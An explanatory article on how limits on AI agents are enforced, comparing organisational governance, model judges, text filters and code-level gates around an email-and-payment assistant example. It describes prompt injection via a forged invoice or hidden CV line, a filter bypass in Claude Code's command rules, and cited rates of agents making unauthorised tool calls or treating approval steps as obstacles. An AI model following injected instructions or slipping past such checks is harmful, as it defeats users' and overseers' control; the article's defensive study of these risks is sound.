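# Enforcing limits on what autonomous AI agents do

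## How an AI agent acts and where a limit can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, moving money, editing a file or passing an instruction to another agent. The harness then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. Companies and individuals who run agents want to limit these actions but disagree about where to place the limit. Some would put it in the organisation's rules, some in the judgement of a model or in filters that read text, and some in code outside the model that the agent cannot override.

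### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a useful example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how it works. When a user types a request, the harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the current folder, any earlier conversation and the request itself. Each tool definition gives a name, a description and the arguments the tool takes. For the tool that runs commands on the user's machine, the arguments include the command, a working folder and a time limit. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call.

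A tool call is a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names the command tool and supplies the command that prints a project's README file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt with an identifier linking it to the call, and queries the model again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model stops requesting tools and ends the turn with a message.

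A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, so other software can inspect the call and refuse it before it takes effect. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a stranger's email, enters the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex attaches a role to each message in the prompt (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), but the role only indicates how much weight the model should give the message, and nothing outside the model enforces that weighting.

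### An assistant that can send email and transfer money

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works with an example small enough to follow in full. An assistant acts for a user through tools such as send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount), under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed cap in a day.
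- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

To enforce the cap, a program keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, adds the proposed amount and compares the sum with the limit. Ray takes the date from a trusted clock, because an agent that could change the date could start a new total. Revocation is simpler and needs only a stored yes or no. The personal-data rule is harder to enforce. A program can look up the recipient on the list, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning. Ray leaves that decision to a judge, a model that scores the text and is sometimes wrong. Ray then proves which rules code can enforce exactly and measures how often judges err.

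Ray places a gate between the proposal and the tool. The gate is a check that allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. Some gates can also refer the action to a person. The gate has to decide before the action takes effect, because a payment that has left the account may not be recoverable. The history it uses to decide includes only actions that took effect, so a blocked transfer does not count towards the cap.

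### Four places for the limit

Suppose the cap is 500 euros a day, the user has already paid a plumber 300 today, and the plumber emails an invoice for another 250. The user tells the assistant to pay it and send a copy to her accountant. The model proposes transfer(plumber, 250), which would take the day's total to 550.

The limit may exist only as a written company policy. Suppose a finance manager has ruled that the assistant may pay no supplier more than 500 a day, and an auditor reads the logs every quarter. Unless someone has also built the cap into the software, a tool call that exceeds it still goes through, so the bank pays the plumber and the auditor finds the breach weeks later. The policy is still needed to establish what software cannot, such as why the limit is 500 and who is responsible for the loss if that proves too high.

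The company can also write the cap into the prompt and rely on the model's judgement. Codex does something similar for commands. Bolin describes a message in its prompt with instructions about when to ask the user for permission. To keep to the cap, the model would have to find the earlier 300 in its context, add the new amount and not make the call. It may well do so. Alternatively, a second model can score the proposed transfer as acceptable or not. Either model could also apply the personal-data rule, which depends on what the invoice shows about the user and whether the accountant is on the list.

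A text filter looks for listed words, commands or text patterns. It can stop the email for the accountant if the message contains a string formatted like a card number. The filter takes little compute and catches the standard formats, but it would miss the same number spelled out in words. It does little to enforce the cap, because the text of a 250-euro transfer is the same whether the day's total is 0 or 300 euros.

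Code between the model and the tool can track the total itself. It adds 300 and 250, and because the sum is above 500, it returns a refusal as the tool's result without contacting the bank. The model may then suggest to the user that the rest wait until tomorrow, but no wording in the prompt can change the arithmetic. The limit fails if the assistant can also pay through a web browser or edit the file that stores the total.

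### Governance, guardrails and enforcement

Organisational governance is the set of roles, written policies, risk assessments, audits and legal duties by which an organisation decides what its AI systems may do and who is responsible for them. The finance manager's rule is an example. A guardrail is any technical check on what a model reads, writes or does, whether or not it can reliably stop the action. The card-number filter and the second model are both guardrails. An enforcement layer is software outside the model that decides whether a proposed action takes effect, and whose decision the model cannot override. The code that keeps the running total is an enforcement layer if the assistant cannot bypass it.

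Writers on the subject use these terms inconsistently. Microsoft (2026) announced an "Agent Governance Toolkit" that mainly enforces policy deterministically, in under a millisecond, which makes it an enforcement layer by the definition above. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* likewise calls an engine that intercepts every agent action a layer of "agent governance". The meaning of "guardrail" varies as much. Ray uses it only for monitors that act on a proposed action before it executes, while Bolin uses it for whatever limits an outside tool provider sets on its own tools. This inconsistency can mislead a buyer, since a company may have "governance" in Microsoft's sense but nobody responsible for the cap, or an excellent policy manual but no mechanism that can stop the payment. When Microsoft introduced a common format for agent controls,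 it complained that developers end up with them scattered across prompts, application code, content classifiers and policy engines.

### What makes a check binding

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a similar problem for the US Air Force, which needed people with different security clearances to share computers. A malicious user with a legitimate account could run his own programs, so keeping outsiders off the machine would not stop him. Anderson's panel recommended a design based on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. An AI agent resembles that user in that its access is legitimate and its next request could be almost anything.

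Anderson set three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that the controlled program can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

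A commercial system at the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of the three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even when it acted on a user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson doubted that such break-in tests could prove a system safe, because a failed attack does not show whether the system is secure.

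By this standard, a language model cannot serve as the email assistant's reference monitor, however well it behaves in trials, because nobody can test it completely. A few lines of code that add up transfers can meet the standard. Anderson also stated that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users and the hardware works. If someone can forge a message that restores the assistant's access after the user has revoked it, even a perfect monitor will allow that access.

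*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017) still reproduced for computer security students four decades later. One of these principles, least privilege, means that every program runs with only the permissions its job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage. For example, an assistant that pays suppliers from one account does not need the password to another.

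Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone has to update that result whenever the authority changes. Such a design can easily break the revocation rule. If the harness checks the assistant's access only at the start of a session and the user revokes it halfway through, the assistant keeps sending the emails.

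Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion, because omissions from a list of what is allowed are easier to notice. If a list of approved recipients lacks the accountant's address, the system refuses a legitimate email and the user soon complains. If a list of forbidden recipients lacks a fraudster's address, the email goes out and nobody notices.

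Security engineers also separate the component that decides from the component that carries out the decision. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first a policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policies and computes an answer. It calls the second a policy enforcement point, which applies the answer when someone requests a protected resource. In the example, the decision point does the calculation, and the enforcement point holds the bank credentials and makes or withholds the payment. A judge model can be the decision point while ordinary code is the enforcement point. The judge's verdict may still be wrong, but the agent cannot ignore it. If the judge only advises the agent, the agent can go ahead even when the judge objects.

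### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The assistant's mistake about a total was accidental, but attackers can cause worse through prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or document that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

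In his title, David C compares prompt injection with a well-known attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent that attack by passing the contents of the field to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets them as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording the phrase.

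The plumber's invoice could be a forgery that contains a hidden instruction to send 400 euros to an account the user has never paid. If the model follows it, the code will correctly apply the daily cap of 500 euros per recipient and still allow the payment, because the total for a new recipient starts at zero.

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. Because the compiler had the necessary permission, the operating system let it write over the billing records.

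Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to indicate which it was using. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that entitles whoever presents it to use a particular object. Under this scheme, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user who has no right to the billing file can't give the compiler a ticket for it.

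The assistant is the same kind of deputy, because it holds the user's authority to pay and takes in text from anyone who writes to her. David C thinks the assistant is a worse case than the compiler, because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in his view, "inherently confusable". He therefore asks designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to treat the remaining risk as the organisation's responsibility. If the organisation cannot tolerate that risk, he suggests, the task may not suit a language model.

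### The positions and the questions that divide them

A deployment can combine every control described so far, so the dispute is largely about which one must still work when the others fail. Advocates of organisational governance start with people, because somebody has to choose the rules, answer for losses and notice when a control has stopped working. Those who favour models and text filters as judges argue that some rules, such as the one on personal data, depend on meaning and context. Supporters of a rule engine want ordinary code to check every tool call, so that the outcome does not depend on the model's compliance. Supporters of tracking where data comes from argue that the same payment is legitimate when the user supplies the account number and fraudulent when the number comes from a stranger's email. Advocates of containment would restrict the files, networks and credentials the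 agent can use, so that a bad decision can do little harm.

Approaches to enforcing limits differ on four questions. The first is how often model judgement and pattern matching fail, especially when someone is trying to make them fail. The second is which rules people can write as code, and how much legitimate work that code blocks. The third is whether limits still hold when one agent delegates to another or several act together. The fourth is whether the enforcement layer in real deployments covers every way an agent can act.

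## The case for governing the organisation

Every limit on an agent starts with a person's decision. For the email assistant, a finance manager set the limit at 500 euros a day, accepted that it would sometimes delay a genuine payment, and found the money to build and maintain the check. If the assistant pays a fraudster anyway, the company has to explain the loss to its customers, its bank or a court. Advocates of organisational governance point out that code can check a payment against the limit, but it can't decide what the limit should be, explain a loss, or compensate anyone if the limit was wrong.

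### Who decides and who answers for harm

An organisation decides whether to use an agent before it decides how to limit it. Six cyber security agencies from five countries make this point in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to give agents only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping the task. Following that advice, the company might set up standing orders for its regular suppliers and never connect a language model to the bank account. An enforcement layer cannot help the company make that choice, because it only handles the actions of an agent the company has already deployed.

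The agencies also describe a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, a company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted identity. Apart from the compromised tool, the software works as the company configured it, but nobody is responsible for checking, months later, whether the agent still needs all that access.

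Legal responsibility stays with the organisation too. An adviser to companies writes in Observer that a bank, for example, answers to its clients and regulators if its agent moves money without authority, even though another company built the model. Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, but organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Mondaq's *Managing The AI Risks In The Financial Sector* summarises a July 2026 bulletin from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI. Under the bulletin, OSFI's existing rules on technology and third-party risk apply to AI, and banks should establish clear accountability and look closely at agents' access rights. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reminds public servants that an agent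 works with authority they have delegated to it.

Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents share a task. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, separate agents plan, retrieve information and execute a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent has only a partial log, so investigators struggle to tell which component caused the error. The agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies in advance. For the email assistant, the policy could name the finance manager as the owner of payment losses, so that the IT department and the software supplier can't blame each other.

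The Observer columnist's main historical case is Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, concealed losses of about £827 million. Leeson ran the bank's Singapore trading operation and also controlled the back office that recorded and settled his trades. The columnist concludes that no agent should control the only authoritative record of its actions, that a second approver should confirm consequential actions, and that companies should extend permissions only for tasks they have had independently tested. Barings also suggests that audit alone is not enough, because the bank's internal auditors had flagged Leeson's dual role a year earlier and management failed to fix the problem promptly.

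Governance specialists also think engineers expect too much of technical controls. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that development teams under time pressure treat output filters as their main safety mechanism, although legal risk usually comes from context. A chatbot can give plausible but wrong financial guidance, or treat a protected group worse than others, without using any blocked words. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their argument is aimed at word and topic filters and is weaker against a program that adds up transfers. But even a correct total doesn't show that the plumber did the work, and somebody has to notice that gap.

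### What the official frameworks require

Governments and standards bodies have issued several frameworks that follow this view. Some of their provisions call for a document, such as a policy or a register of AI systems, and others call for a process, such as a risk assessment or an incident drill. Only some call for a technical control that acts while the agent is running, which is the only kind that can stop the plumber's second payment.

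The two best-known general frameworks deal mostly with documents and processes. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance and divided the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. Neither framework prescribes a gate on individual tool calls, so a company can be certified without having built its transfer cap into software.

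NIST has since begun work specifically on agents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it plans to revise its general guide to incident response, write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, and examine how logging should change. The plans follow a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, in which case a response that starts when a person reads an alert will often start too late.

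The EU AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* sets out the articles that matter most for agents. Article 12 requires a technical record-keeping function that operates at run time but only records what happens. Article 14 requires human oversight by suitably qualified staff who can follow what the system is doing and step in or shut it down, so it calls for both a working stop mechanism and someone competent to use it. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess and document the effect on fundamental rights. TechTarget gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An assistant that pays tradespeople would probably not be high-risk, while one that screens job applicants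 generally would be.

Singapore wrote its framework specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, presents it as a combination of technical and non-technical measures. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) lists limits on agents' powers, checkpoints for human approval, access only to whitelisted services, and responsibilities for users. The limits and the whitelist are run-time controls if a company builds them into software, and a checkpoint is one if the agent can't continue without a person's approval. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the authority behind the framework added recommendations and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and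 automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Automation bias matters for the checkpoints because a manager who approves every payment without reading it adds no protection.

The Australian Signals Directorate guide, written by six agencies, goes further towards run-time control. Under governance, it recommends policies, staff training and a central policy decision point for each action. It also calls for constraints that agents cannot override, and warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Elsewhere it recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. The guide therefore recommends both deterministic code and model judgement, but does not specify which should prevail when they disagree.

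In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers incidents caused by the agent itself. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The agencies use the term "super intelligence", which, as MeriTalk explains, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

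Many of the agencies' recommendations are run-time controls. Operators should restrict an agent's network access, where possible to a list of approved destinations, and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also be able to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly. One recommendation covers both a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

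Organisations should also run drills, set criteria for incident severity and work with independent auditors. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they should assess the risks in a structured way before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and begin only when leadership is satisfied with the result. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that, after an incident, operators should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent.

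NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies or controls, and they give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If the email assistant miscounts and pays the plumber 550 euros, the company may have a control incident. If it pays a fraudster because of an instruction hidden in a forged invoice, the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker, so the definition doesn't cover it, even though the loss may be the same or larger.

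An executive at the security vendor Mitiga objects to this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also complains that the monitoring practices cover the model, the harness, the host computer and the network but omit the credentials and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act. For the email assistant, these would include the token that gives it access to the bank account. His company has an interest in selling security, but the complaint is fair for deployers, who are only a secondary audience for the guide.

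Canada's national AI safety institute has published guidance on containing AI agents. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute developed it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* (2026). Kervin's *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (2026) describes recommendations for restricting agents' access and reducing the damage when something goes wrong. Restricted access is a technical control, but someone in each organisation still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn* reported that scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had called for stronger containment in an open letter in October.

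### Audits, contracts and insurance

Since most of these frameworks are voluntary, their supporters look for other ways to make companies follow them. The Observer columnist puts most weight on purchasing power. Large banks, health systems and retailers already impose risk requirements on their suppliers and could, within the limits of competition law, agree on common terms for AI. The columnist's proposed terms would require independent test results for the intended use, access to evidence after an incident, and corrective action when an agreed control fails. They would also let the buyer suspend the system while the supplier fixes it. Contracts could require evidence of the practices in NIST's risk framework, which would give that voluntary document some legal force between the parties.

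Insurance could give companies a financial reason to enforce limits on their agents. Cyber insurers required multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, and companies that wanted to stay insured installed it. The columnist sees the same process beginning with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed with input from JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and others. Independent auditors verify compliance, and insurers are basing policies on the standard. For the email assistant, an insurer might cover fraudulent transfers only if an auditor has confirmed that the cap works in software, which would give the finance manager a reason to move the cap from the policy manual into software.

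To set a premium, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses. Banks have pooled anonymised records of their operational losses since 2002 through ORX, an association whose banking database now holds more than a million events. No equivalent exists for AI, and in the columnist's experience companies don't even define an AI incident the same way. PACT AI, a group launched in 2026, brings together deployers, insurers and technical experts around independent verification, but its members have yet to show that they will adopt common requirements. The columnist also concedes that companies have reasons to underreport incidents and to settle for weak standards.

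Public pledges constrain companies less than contracts do. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In November, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call" under which the companies agree to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced.

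### Dependence on the model provider

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that every major approach to AI governance now in operation depends on the cooperation of the company that provides the model. That company controls its safety training, output filters and internal review boards. Regulators have real powers, but they depend on what the company reports and the access it allows.

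Sawaf compares governing with refereeing. In his view, refereeing requires a judge whose authority comes from outside the team, so a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing at all. He contrasts AI with financial audit, drug approval and bank supervision, where an outside body can examine the process itself. As an illustration, he cites a press report that OpenAI went ahead with a plan to allow adult content after its safety staff had raised concerns. He acknowledges that this is a single report and doesn't offer it as proof.

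He counts a framework as a failure unless it covers the whole range of threats at once, from a harmful answer to one user, through deliberate misuse, to an agent taking consequential action that no human has approved. To meet this standard, he proposes a structurally separate layer that evaluates the system's behaviour while it runs and whose decisions are open to outside inspection.

The objection is strongest where only the provider has the necessary information. A company that rents a model can't inspect its training. If the provider also hosts the agent, it keeps the detailed record of the agent's steps, as the Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar. A contract can give the customer access to that record, but a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

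Sawaf's claim does not hold for controls that the deploying company operates itself. The program that totals the assistant's transfers runs on the company's own systems and will block the 250 euros whether or not the model's maker cooperates. But his argument about separate judges still applies inside the company. If the team that built the assistant also writes the rule, keeps the log and audits the results, it combines roles much as Leeson did at Barings.

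### From a policy sentence to a check

The most common criticism of organisational governance is that it has no direct effect on the agent. In *Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić argues that inventories, risk registers, checklists and later reviews apply only to the organisation. By the time a reviewer has finished a checklist, conditions in the live system have changed. A dashboard may show that every process is in order while an agent does something nobody anticipated. In the plumber's case, the written cap has no effect when the model proposes the transfer.

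Defenders of governance reply that a company can translate its rules into code. TechTarget calls this "governance as code". Staff express a rule in a machine-readable policy language and install it where the agent calls its tools, so that a program evaluates each request before execution and can write a time-stamped record of the decision. The transfer cap shows what the translation involves:

| Stage | The transfer cap |
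|---|---|
| Policy sentence | The assistant may pay no supplier more than 500 euros a day. |
| Owner | The finance manager, who approves any change to the figure and answers for losses |
| Measurable condition | For each recipient account and calendar day, completed transfers plus the proposed one come to no more than 500 euros. |
| Executable check | Before contacting the bank, the gate adds 250 to the stored total of 300 and refuses, because 550 exceeds 500. |
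| Log entry | Time, agent, recipient account, proposed amount, previous total, limit, version of the rule, decision |
| Audit | An auditor compares the log with the bank statements and attempts a transfer above the cap in a test system. |

Most of the difficulty lies in the measurable condition. The policy sets a limit per supplier, but the program counts by account number, so a plumber with two accounts could receive 1,000 euros in a day. "A day" could mean a calendar day or any period of 24 hours. With calendar days, the assistant could pay 500 euros at 23:50 and another 500 at 00:10. The program also needs an instruction for when it can't read the stored total. Refusing the payment is safer, but a database fault would then stop all payments to suppliers. A programmer who settles these points alone is making company policy, perhaps without realising it. The finance manager should therefore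 approve the measurable condition as well as the original sentence.

The log entry lets other people reconstruct the decision, but the log covers only the calls that went through the gate. If the assistant found another way to pay, perhaps through the bank's website, the payment would appear on the bank statement but not in the log, and an auditor could find it by comparing the two. This comparison is reliable only if the agent controls neither record, so the Australian Signals Directorate guide, which six agencies produced, recommends that agents have no write access to logs. The audit can reveal a gap in the check, but only after the payment, when the money may already be gone.

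Mavračić, who founded a company in this field, instead wants executable rules to travel with agents, so that they "carry their own rules and enforce them internally". This would apply the rules as the agent makes each decision and might help when agents work far from any central server. But if the model interprets the rules and decides whether to comply, it is evaluating itself, which fails Anderson's requirement that the controlled program be unable to alter the check. A separate program that the agent cannot change could meet the requirement, even on the same machine.

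Translation also leaves some duties with people. TechTarget lists several decisions a policy engine can't make, including legal interpretation, the assessment of fundamental rights and the company's tolerance for risk. Another is whether a system counts as high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, which depends on the system's intended purpose and the setting in which it operates. A policy engine can send an unusual payment to a person for approval, but it can't determine whether that person has the knowledge, time and authority to refuse.

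### Rules that contain a word such as "appropriate"

The cap translates fairly well because it contains a number. Suppose the finance manager had instead written that the assistant may make only appropriate payments to suppliers. A person can apply this rule to cases nobody foresaw, and would probably approve 600 euros for an emergency repair to a burst pipe but refuse 450 euros for work that never took place.

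A programmer has to replace the word with conditions that software can test. The program might, for instance, allow a payment if the supplier is on an approved list, the invoice matches an order, and the day's total stays within 500 euros. These conditions are clear and an auditor can test them, but they fail in both of the manager's cases. They block payment for the burst pipe because it exceeds the cap, and they can allow payment for work that never took place if somebody placed an order for it. More conditions would help with some of these cases, but each needs reliable data, such as confirmation from someone other than the plumber that the repair is finished.

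The official guidance contains many vague terms. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to limit an agent's access to what is "necessary" for its tasks, and their definition of an incident depends on whether an action was "significant". The vagueness is partly deliberate, since the same guidance has to serve very different organisations. Each organisation must write its own lists and thresholds, so two companies can follow the same recommendation but set very different limits. An auditor who checks only that a company has defined "necessary" will pass both.

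A company that wants to keep "appropriate" in its rule can send doubtful payments to a person. This preserves the judgement that the conditions leave out, but it takes staff time and delays legitimate payments, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of requests may start approving them by habit. The company can instead have a language model judge every payment against the rule. The model is fast enough to do this, but it will sometimes judge wrongly.

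## The case for letting models and text filters judge actions

Some developers use language models and simpler text filters to enforce rules that depend on meaning, and accept that both sometimes make mistakes. For the email assistant, the main such rule is the ban on emailing personal data to anyone not on the approved list.

### A rule in the system prompt

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the harness places before the user's request each time it queries the model. The company adds a sentence telling the assistant never to email personal data to anyone who isn't on the list, and includes the list. When the user asks the assistant to forward the plumber's invoice to her accountant, the model reads the rule, the list and the invoice together. If the invoice shows her home address and the accountant isn't on the list, the model should ask her before it calls send_email. The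 company can add or change such a rule in a minute, without writing any software.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) counts 5,017 constraints that agent systems place on their calls to language models. Program code enforces about 78% of them, but 28% of the constraints that depend on meaning exist only in the prompt. Code cannot check some of these, such as a request to reason carefully. In other cases, developers rely on the prompt even though code could enforce the constraint. In the trading system TradingAgents, for example, the prompt limits the market analyst to eight indicators and requires their exact names, but the code checks neither condition.

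Instructions can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a measurement in which the production harness and system prompt together cut an agent's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also cites a test in which the rate of unauthorised tool calls was 48.5% to 68.5% under prompt-only control, and 4% to 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. A specific instruction seems to work better than a general one, but some unauthorised calls still go through.

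### Self-evaluation

In self-evaluation, the acting model, or another copy of it, reviews the plan before the action is taken. The harness holds back the send_email call, shows the model the draft, the recipient and the rule, and asks whether the email would break the rule. If the model answers yes, it can remove the home address from the draft or ask the user what to do. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language in which developers can require this step only before high-risk tasks, so the model doesn't have to do a review before every web search.

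Reviewing the email is a narrower task than drafting it, because the model only has to compare one draft with one rule. To write the draft, it had to work out what the user wanted, find the invoice and compose a message. The company also doesn't need to train or buy a second model. However, a copy of the same model may repeat the original mistake when it reviews the draft.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. They prefer a separate model call that only approves or denies actions, partly because developers can test and improve it independently of the agent.

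### A separate judge

The harness can instead send the proposed tool call to a second model, the judge, together with the company's rule and some context, such as the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. The judge returns a score for how likely the action is to break the rule, say between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the email to the accountant scores 0.7, the harness withholds the email and returns a refusal to the assistant. Code can also look up the recipient first, so the judge only has to read emails to people who aren't on the list.

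Some judges are general-purpose models given suitable instructions, and others are guard models trained to classify content or behaviour as safe or unsafe. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) lists several recent guard models. Qwen3Guard classifies prompts and responses, AgentDoG 1.5 monitors agents in real time with lightweight models, and ToolSafe gives the agent guidance before a proposed action runs.

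A guard model built for text can also judge actions if the harness converts them into text. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) did this with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. It flattened each action's arguments into text and denied the action if the model's output contained "unsafe". For an assistant sending an email, that text would be the recipient's address and the body of the email.

### Pattern matching

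Pattern matching looks for listed words, commands or text formats in a prompt, an output or a tool call. In the simplest case, the assistant's harness searches each outgoing email for phrases such as "date of birth" or "passport number". A more precise filter looks for the standard format of a bank account number. Both checks take almost no time, cost almost nothing and always give the same result for the same text.

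Coding agents use patterns to control commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can require approval for any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns that this rule misses a push if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push".

Small classifiers learn from examples instead of using a fixed list of phrases. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes two that specialise in detecting prompt injection, Meta's Prompt Guard and a detector from the security company ProtectAI. One of these could scan the plumber's email before the assistant reads it and flag a hidden instruction even if it contains no listed phrase. Prompt Guard is smaller than the original Llama Guard, which has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it costs less to run on every incoming message.

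### Misses and false alarms

A check's miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 emails to unlisted recipients in a year, and 20 of them contain personal data. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge might block 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Most of the 67 emails it blocks are harmless because forbidden emails are rare.

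If the company raises the threshold to 0.8, the judge might block only 10 harmless emails, lowering the false-alarm rate to about 1%. But it might also block only 14 of the 20 forbidden emails, raising the miss rate to 30%. The company has to decide which setting is better by weighing the harm from a leak against the harm from a delayed email.

Ray measured this trade-off on a small curated set of tool calls. For each judge, Ray chose a target miss rate, used part of the data to set a threshold that should meet it, and tested the threshold on the rest. The table gives averages over 400 random splits of the data for judges with three and seven billion parameters.

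| Target miss rate | 3-billion judge: misses | 3-billion judge: false alarms | 7-billion judge: misses | 7-billion judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% | 6.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% | 10.0% | 3% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 9% | 11.0% | 3% |

At the strictest target, both judges blocked everything. At the 10% target, the smaller judge blocked more than half of the permitted actions, while the larger one blocked very few. A better judge can therefore lower the false-alarm rate without missing more violations, which changing the threshold cannot do. But larger models did not consistently do better in Ray's other tests, so size is an unreliable guide to quality.

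A single summary score can make a useless check look good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour, 52.7% of them labelled unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%. On F1, a common measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, it scores 0.690 and beats five of the 21 real models. Developers therefore need to report both error rates.

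### Meaning, context and unforeseen cases

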